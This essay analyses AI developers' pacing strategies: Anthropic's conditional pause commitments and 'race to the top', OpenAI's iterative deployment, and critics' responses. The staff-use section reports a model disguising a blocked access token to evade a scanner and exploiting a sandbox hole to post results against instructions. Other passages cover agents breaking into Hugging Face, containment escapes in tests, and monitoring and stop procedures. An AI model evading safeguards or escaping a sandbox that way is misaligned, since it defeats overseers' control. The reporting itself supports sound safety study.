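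Conditional promises may also make strategic sense. If Anthropic promises to be careful whatever happens, rivals benefit from its caution without doing anything in return, whereas a promise to match careful rivals gives them a reason to be careful. The second scenario works somewhat like this, but it would be more effective if each rival could trigger it alone. A company that improves its safeguards cannot count on Anthropic to respond in kind, because Anthropic's duty also depends on every other company with a comparable model.

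GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They could do so even in good faith. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and a terrorist needs access to only one. Each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its model would make no difference while the other four remain available. So all five keep selling, even though withdrawing all five models would remove the danger.

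Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and has set rules for using it. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument casually or in secret, but they don't prevent it from acting on the argument.

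The conditions are also hard to check. Anthropic can promise to match its competitors' safeguards only "as far as we can tell", and the competitors keep many of those safeguards private. A company also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are careless, since that would remove its duty to wait. GovAI welcomed the risk reports and safety roadmaps that Anthropic must now publish, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. That review helps outsiders judge Anthropic's own safeguards, but Appendix A depends on what other companies are doing. Evaluators who work inside several labs could help if the labs let them report whether each one's safeguards met a common standard.

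## Iterative deployment as OpenAI's lesson from withholding

OpenAI's safety policy lets it loosen some safeguards when a rival is careless. The company also argues for releasing models regardless of what rivals do, because people learn more about a model's dangers by using it than by keeping it in a laboratory. If this is right, a developer that withholds a model may reduce safety as well as lose sales. OpenAI therefore releases successive models early so that it and society can learn from each one before the next arrives, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

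### How the doctrine developed

After its experiment with GPT-2, OpenAI changed how it gave people access to its models. In June 2020 it began letting developers and researchers use GPT-3 through its API, which became a paid service. The API let OpenAI see what customers did with the model, limit how much text they generated and cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI first gave access to a small private group, then dropped the waiting list once it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

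OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that this experience had taught the company far more than research alone could have. It presented the approach as OpenAI's own, not as one that every developer should adopt. A year later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. It argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, because people can adapt while the stakes are fairly low and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". By 2025, OpenAI had concluded in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

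The argument for iterative deployment has three premises: use reveals harms that laboratory tests miss, society adapts to small steps better than to large ones, and withholding models makes the eventual change more sudden. Scott Alexander restated the case in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people can prepare better, whether for aligning a superintelligence or coping with unemployment, if change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about.

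### What people did with GPT-3

Before OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, it worried most about political disinformation. By 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Some of this misuse surprised OpenAI, and some was more common than it had expected. Laboratory testers might well have thought of medical spam, but could not have learned how many customers would try it.

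OpenAI also reconsidered one of its safeguards after customers began using GPT-3. It had limited the length of the model's output because people behind earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles. When it tested longer output with a few customers, it found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

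However, nobody could have used GPT-3 to produce spam if OpenAI had kept the model to itself. Some harms also grow with use even after the developer has noticed them. By 2022 OpenAI knew its models had sometimes contributed to job losses in work such as copywriting, although they had also created jobs and it did not know the net effect. It acknowledged that fully automated copywriting could help the people selling the text while making public information worse. Banning a few abusive accounts would not fix that, because ordinary customers would be causing it.

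Learning from release therefore works best when the harm is small, visible and reversible, which is mostly true of spam but would not be true of help with a biological weapon.

### Lessons from staff use

OpenAI's most detailed recent example comes from internal use. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited number of staff were using the model, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had not caught.

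In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post publicly on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

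OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

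This is good evidence for supervised use by a small group, but weaker evidence for early public release. The lesson about output length also came from a small pilot. A developer could learn much of what OpenAI learned while withholding the model from nearly everyone.

The GitHub post also shows how hard it can be to reverse a release. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method was only a way to train a small language model faster, but a dangerous technique could spread the same way.

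### Whether society adapts to small steps

ChatGPT did draw regulators' attention to AI, which supports OpenAI's view that people prepare for what they can see. Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that daily life "just kept going" after computers learned to converse convincingly, and that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although the best systems could do much more. Perhaps small steps are easy to absorb. But people may also have stopped paying attention to them, in which case three years of frequent releases since ChatGPT had not prepared the public very well.

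In some fields, adapting requires specific work, such as repairing vulnerable software before the hacking tools that could attack it become widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window" and urges developers and governments to help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. That argument supports giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, rather than a general release. OpenAI now reserves some of its strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology for experts it has vetted.

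Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI worked this way, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones.

### Whether withholding stores up a jump

Suppose a developer improves its best model by 10 points a month and releases nothing for six months. When it releases a model, the public faces a jump of 60 points. But if a rival is four months behind and releases each model as soon as it is ready, the public already has 20 of those points by then, so the jump is only 40. As long as the closest rival keeps releasing, the jump can't exceed the developer's lead. For most of the restraint since 2022, that limits the jump to a few months of progress.

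A pause in training could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2023, many people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly, partly because computing power would accumulate during a long wait and let developers train much larger models as soon as they resumed. This is a serious objection to a long, industry-wide pause if chipmakers keep producing chips. It hardly applies to one company that pauses alone, because its rivals would keep putting new chips to use.

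The claim about a sudden jump is therefore weakest when a developer with close rivals holds back alone, which describes most of OpenAI's decisions since ChatGPT. The claim would matter more to a developer with a lead of several years.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of a mistaken way of thinking. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, so it could learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

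Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that March. He had been closely involved in the decisions about releasing GPT-2 and was the first of eight authors on the 2022 post about lessons from GPT-3. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage praised most of the new post but said that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of its caution had rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

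The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months and studied how people responded between releases. The dangers it listed, such as spam and fake news, did not depend on a leap to AGI. OpenAI has better support for calling the caution outsized, since it found no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not have known that in advance. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make, but the evidence for his account does not depend on his memory.

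Mowshowitz took a similar view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that the staged release let OpenAI test whether GPT-2 was harmless while it could still stop. OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already published, but it could withhold the next one.

Brundage was more worried about the future than about the history, because he thought the post set up a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify caution, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI had not proposed such a rule. It wrote that a model's risks might become unacceptable, in which case the company might limit access to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

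Still, a company that relies on experience could drift towards the rule that Brundage feared. If each release carried a 5% chance of serious harm, the company would have a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without any. It might then conclude that its critics had been alarmist, even though the eleventh release would be as dangerous as the first, or possibly more dangerous if models were becoming more capable.

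Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, went further and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That seems too harsh for the early use of GPT-3, which OpenAI expanded slowly and monitored. It would more fairly describe releasing a model with dangerous abilities to find out what people did with it.

### Whether early release adds to race pressure

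In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment. The 2025 post discusses misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption, but not races between developers. It suggests that people judged the release of ChatGPT differently because some expected sudden progress and others gradual progress.

Mowshowitz replied that this missed ChatGPT's main effect, which was to act as a "starting gun" for spending on AI and interest in it. That effect would be the same whether progress was sudden or gradual. Google's rush to release Bard supports him. He also argued that if developers get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, they influence one another's decisions.

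Frequent releases could, however, help companies trust one another to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the lead a company can build in secret grows with the time between its deployments, so releasing models every two months instead of every six would cut that lead by two-thirds. But this would help only if the companies wanted to slow down, and those that wanted to race would learn from each release what they had to beat.

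Iterative deployment is also what a company with a product to sell would want to do anyway, though that does not make it wrong. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better, in its alignment research, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that safety and profit would not always coincide, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align.

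Mowshowitz's test was whether a company uses iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI passed it at least twice in 2026, when it suspended staff access to its long-running model and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both warnings came from inside the company, not from a public release.

Competition could still weaken the test through the clause about careless rivals that OpenAI added to its safety framework a month after the dispute with Brundage. One company might release a model to learn from it, and another might cite that release to justify its own. OpenAI's conditions for using the clause make this harder but do not rule it out.

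### Danger before any release

Iterative deployment offers little protection if a model causes harm before anyone outside the company can use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the agents' safeguards.

Earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this, because they usually stopped when they met a barrier, so weak barriers were often enough. A model that kept trying could get through them, even if its other abilities had improved only gradually. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and it acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

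OpenAI had recognized the problem in principle in 2023, when it wrote that independent review might become important before developers started training future systems. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI did not place any model at that level until Astra in September 2026, so the rule had not applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

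### Reviews before staff use and before release

In November 2026 OpenAI set out a three-stage process with a safety review before each move to a wider group of users. The table follows the description in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
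| Staff use | Lets employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | Offers it to outside people and organizations | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay real sessions from Codex, the company's programming assistant. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and automated attacks, and looks again at the alerts the model set off during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

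OpenAI still learns from use under this approach, but it now has to produce evidence that a model is safe enough for a small group before that group can use it. The results then help OpenAI decide whether to give more people access. The process resembles the staged release of GPT-2 more than the 2025 post's criticism of that release would suggest. One difference is that OpenAI first gave the public small versions of GPT-2, whereas it now starts with a small group of users.

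The move to staff use is the harder of the two to judge. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but alignment becomes one of its main protections once employees use the model. The review therefore depends heavily on tests. These can miss serious failures, as the long-running model had shown, so monitoring has to catch the rest. When a research model reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models.

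Laboratory tests can also improve. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. Waiting for ordinary use to reveal those flaws would have been reckless.

OpenAI runs the reviews itself. Under the 2025 framework, its leaders can reject its internal safety advisory group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Each review is a small act of unilateral restraint, because a rival that skips such reviews can release sooner. OpenAI wrote in August that its tighter security had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

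The reviews do not give the public a chance to adapt to models that only OpenAI's staff use, and those models may become more important. In 2026 OpenAI expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Outsiders would then learn about some of the most consequential uses of AI mainly from OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI now investigates every failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose making an incident public. If staff disagree about publishing one, the safety advisory group decides.

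## The "race to the top" as Anthropic's lesson from withholding

OpenAI defends early release mainly as a way to learn from use. Anthropic defends competing at the frontier on the grounds that a careful company there can lead rivals to copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". On this view, a company that holds back can lose sales and, if it falls behind, some of its power to improve its rivals' practices.

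### How one company is meant to improve the others

In the second part of his pacing essay, Amodei describes three ways a "race to the top" can happen. Anthropic publishes technical safety methods that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. He thinks that together these can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

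Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is in a good position to know what candidates told him, but he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one.

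If he is right, a rival should copy a practice when adopting it would hurt the company less than losing people and customers over it. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. A company might find it cheaper to let in outside evaluators than to risk losing even one such engineer. It would be much less willing to delay a large training run for the same reason. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones.

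A race to the top also requires publicity. Anthropic did not announce that it was withholding Claude in 2022, so no job candidate or journalist could ask OpenAI why it was not doing the same.

Amodei expects several companies to have powerful AI, so the precautions of all of them matter. He says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, a race in which the winner's precautions would matter most.

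He concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to improve others' practices, but it also speeds up the whole field. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 14.3%. A careful fourth developer enters with a 3% risk, and its example lowers the others' risk to 4% each. The overall risk barely changes, falling to 14.2%. If the added competition makes the other three rush, and their risk goes back up to 4.5% each, the overall risk rises to 15.5%. For its strategy to work, Anthropic therefore has to be careful itself and also lower its rivals' risk by more than the added competition raises it.

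### From staying near the frontier to leading it

Amodei presents the race to the top as the idea behind Anthropic's founding, but the company did not always believe that it had to lead. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and so did not witness the initial uncertainty, but Anthropic's early statements fit this account.

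*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's March 2023 essay, argued that safety researchers needed access to large models because some dangers might appear only in very capable models and some safety methods worked only on them. Anthropic also wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it had prioritized safety research over releasing Claude in 2022, and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This approach may partly explain why Anthropic delayed Claude's release even after ChatGPT's launch, when it could no longer prevent a race.

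Some people understood this approach as a lasting promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking Anthropic would build models as good as any for its own research but release only the second best, and wait for someone else to go first.

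Claude 2, released in 2023, fitted that understanding because it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was better than GPT-4 in some ways and, by Anthropic's own account, advanced the frontier. Critics accused the company of breaking its word. Some employees replied that staying behind had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

The evidence for a promise is people's recollections of private conversations, and a description of current strategy can easily sound like a pledge. But several people with no obvious reason to invent a promise formed the same impression, so Anthropic's leaders probably said something close to one. The leaders also did little to prepare those people for the change in strategy. Some people who had relied on the old strategy were surprised again in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

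The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release of Claude 3 Opus by arguing that competition would reduce total investment. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors could expect it to charge high prices and would invest heavily in it. With two similar companies, investors would not know which would win and would expect lower profits from both. In the post's example, OpenAI alone gets X billion dollars, while two competitors get X/3 each, so the total falls by a third.

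The argument depends on that fall, but investors do not seem to have behaved this way. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026. A dominant OpenAI might have raised more than both companies did, but a strong second company could just as well have convinced investors that AI was worth backing. The post also acknowledged that having more leading companies would make an agreement to stop less likely, but dismissed this because no agreement was in sight. That was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now that the labs are discussing how to slow down together.

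### Which practices spread

Anthropic's best example of influence is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In its February 2026 post about version 3.0, Anthropic claimed that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the first RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

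Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies don't prove Anthropic's influence, because the companies were under the same regulatory pressure. The dates partly support this objection. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a second summit, in Seoul, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of the 11 companies probably needed no other reason to adopt a policy. OpenAI adopted its policy before the Seoul promise and before any law required one, so Anthropic's example is more likely to have influenced it. Anthropic may have given companies a model to copy and brought some policies forward by a few months, but it is hard to credit Anthropic with the whole trend.

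California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, and GovAI says the voluntary ones served as a foundation for the rules. A company can influence its rivals by showing lawmakers that a practice is feasible, even if no rival would have copied it willingly.

Weaker practices may spread in the same way. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote about careless competitors preceded similar clauses from Google and OpenAI in 2025. No one has shown that either company copied Anthropic. But these exceptions appeared a few months apart, so they are evidence of a race in the other direction if similar timing among safety policies is evidence of a race to the top.

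Embedded evaluators are a more recent case. OpenAI announced its own two months after Anthropic committed to them and used much the same term. Anthropic very likely influenced the form of OpenAI's program. But OpenAI also had to restore trust after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the White House Accord had called for similar steps, so OpenAI might have invited outsiders in anyway, perhaps on different terms.

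| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety policy (2023) | OpenAI followed in three months and Google DeepMind in eight | Government requests, the Seoul promises and, later, laws |
| Added filters against bioweapons (2025) | Some companies built similar ones | Their own safety policies and test results |
| Let in embedded evaluators (2026) | OpenAI named its own two months later | The Hugging Face attack and the White House Accord |
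| Refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms (2026) | OpenAI, Google and others accepted similar terms | The money, and the government's retaliation against Anthropic |
| Delayed pretraining (2026) | No one had publicly followed by early December | Rivals had only days to respond |

Rivals copied the practices that cost them little revenue, but not the one that would have lost them a large customer. OpenAI did put some limits into its Pentagon contract, and it might have asked for fewer if Anthropic's refusal had not been in the news.

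Customers can also penalize a developer for taking precautions. Amodei says that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Zarkesh gives another example. Anthropic decided to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it keeps no copies of what a business sends to its models, and then reversed the decision. Keeping records makes misuse easier to investigate, but many businesses do not want an AI company to hold their data.

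One critic, CA23 (2026), concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Amodei had to defend the strategy publicly after someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people take it as what the company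 is asking for.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic was still not addressing the central issue. He listed nine of its actions that seemed to contradict its stated concern about safety. Amodei answered on October 21 in a post that had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz summarized the exchange, which falls into three groups.

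| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team and $500 billion in computing deals, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and lets Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and began before he called for pacing |
| It dropped the unconditional promise to pause, and wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
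| It blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a configuration mistake in a letter to Congress, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei answered more broadly that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top. He said he had learned repeatedly that its forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A company that believes this will want chips, computing deals and faster research. But Anthropic also speeds up the field by pursuing these things, so calling them ordinary business does not answer Calvin's objection. They are justified only if they give Anthropic enough influence.

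Amodei then offered nine choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer:

- It helped to pass SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.
- It built very strict safeguards against biological misuse.
- It delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models.
- It published a policy proposal called *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
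- It refused the Pentagon's terms.
- It supported controls on chip exports.
- It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control.
- It published extensive reports on its models and their risks.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He said that Anthropic first had the Mythos models in February and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. The delay was about four months counted from February, or nine weeks counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Ordinary pre-release testing would have taken up some of the time before the announcement, so Anthropic probably gave up somewhere between nine weeks and four months.

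Amodei acknowledged that a skeptic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz thought circumstances had forced several of them, but he did not regard any as a scheme. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence for the race to the top, because most of the items do not involve a rival changing its behavior. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to support them. SB 53 is the clearest exception, because a law binds rivals whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example.

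Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to weaken a bill, SB 1047, so that the state could sue a developer only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. It later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it.

Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic could be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic looked good to people who believe careful engineering can make AI safe, and much worse to those who think the problem is harder. If careful engineering is enough, spreading it to every company would solve most of the problem, but if more is needed, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still build something dangerous, and build it sooner.

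### The belief that Anthropic must stay ahead

Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in the summer of 2026, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with the company in it. The letter accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. Its argument is that good intentions can themselves lead a company to race:

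1. Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead therefore seems altruistic.
3. Any precaution that might cost Anthropic its position then seems to endanger the world as well as the company.
4. So the company compromises on safety to stay in front, and needs a very strong reason to do anything that risks falling behind.

The argument also gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its rivals, because its own acceleration would be harder to justify on safety grounds if OpenAI were fairly trustworthy. Zarkesh says this motivated reasoning affects individuals too, since people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh adds that it was hard to recognize from inside the company.

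Anthropic may have a self-serving reason to distrust OpenAI, but its distrust may also be partly deserved, since OpenAI's agents did break into another company. But OpenAI has also paused training, admitted outside evaluators and published its models' perplexity scores. Zarkesh calls publishing the scores a "true olive branch", because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. In this case OpenAI set the example, and Anthropic would have to match it. Zarkesh also recognizes that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it.

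In the letter, a former insider argues that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward, helped Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's answers, and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. The letter also argues that Anthropic's distrust of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. These are judgments rather than measurements, but Amodei concedes the general point that being ahead accelerates the field.

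EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that leading by example has less effect when labs do not trust or talk to one another. A rival that distrusts Anthropic may see a proposed safety standard as an attempt to gain an advantage. The competition that gives Anthropic its influence could also make rivals less willing to listen.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for embedding evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety work. The last two show that Anthropic can put its lead at risk, which answers part of the criticism. Zarkesh does not want Anthropic to shut down and thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good if it questions the beliefs that got it there.

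CA23 doubts that the race to the top is Anthropic's real strategy. It infers from the company's behavior that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead doing alignment research. Anthropic would then finish developing superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that changes the world's strategic situation. This plan is close to the race to be first that Amodei says he is not running. CA23 expects it to fail, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

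Outsiders can't easily tell the two strategies apart, because both require the best model and a lot of computing power. They diverge when Anthropic has to choose between keeping its lead and influencing others. Publishing a safety method that helps rivals release sooner would fit the race to the top, while keeping it secret would fit CA23's account. The November delay fits both, since Anthropic gave up some of its lead to work on alignment and also asked Congress to bind everyone.

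### Whether example can replace regulation

Karpf largely grants that Amodei's motives are good. He objects that a company with commercial ambitions should not design the rules for its own industry, whatever its motives. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Voluntary evaluators have no such power, and Anthropic can withdraw their access.

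Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, many of them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

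Some evidence counts against such complete capture. METR, one of the groups that examine Anthropic, publicly questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports, as Mowshowitz noted, although it agreed that the risk was low. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, approved accounts it should have challenged. But METR's willingness to criticize a report it broadly accepts does not show what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic had to stop training.

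In his November essay, Amodei answers Karpf in part by asking Congress to require embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would prevent Anthropic from sending them away, though it would not by itself settle who pays them. Karpf would still object to letting the industry shape the law, and the leaked draft bill gave him good reason to.

Other critics think Anthropic's example matters less than its participation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), was not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others, but he was confident that anyone who does so has a greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". On November 18, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published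 a statement accusing the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed the statement.

Amodei can reply that he has asked for laws that would slow Anthropic along with everyone else, and that he would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. But his strategy relies on recruits, customers and journalists rewarding the company they consider most responsible. If they believe critics like these, Anthropic will have less influence over its rivals even if it keeps its lead.
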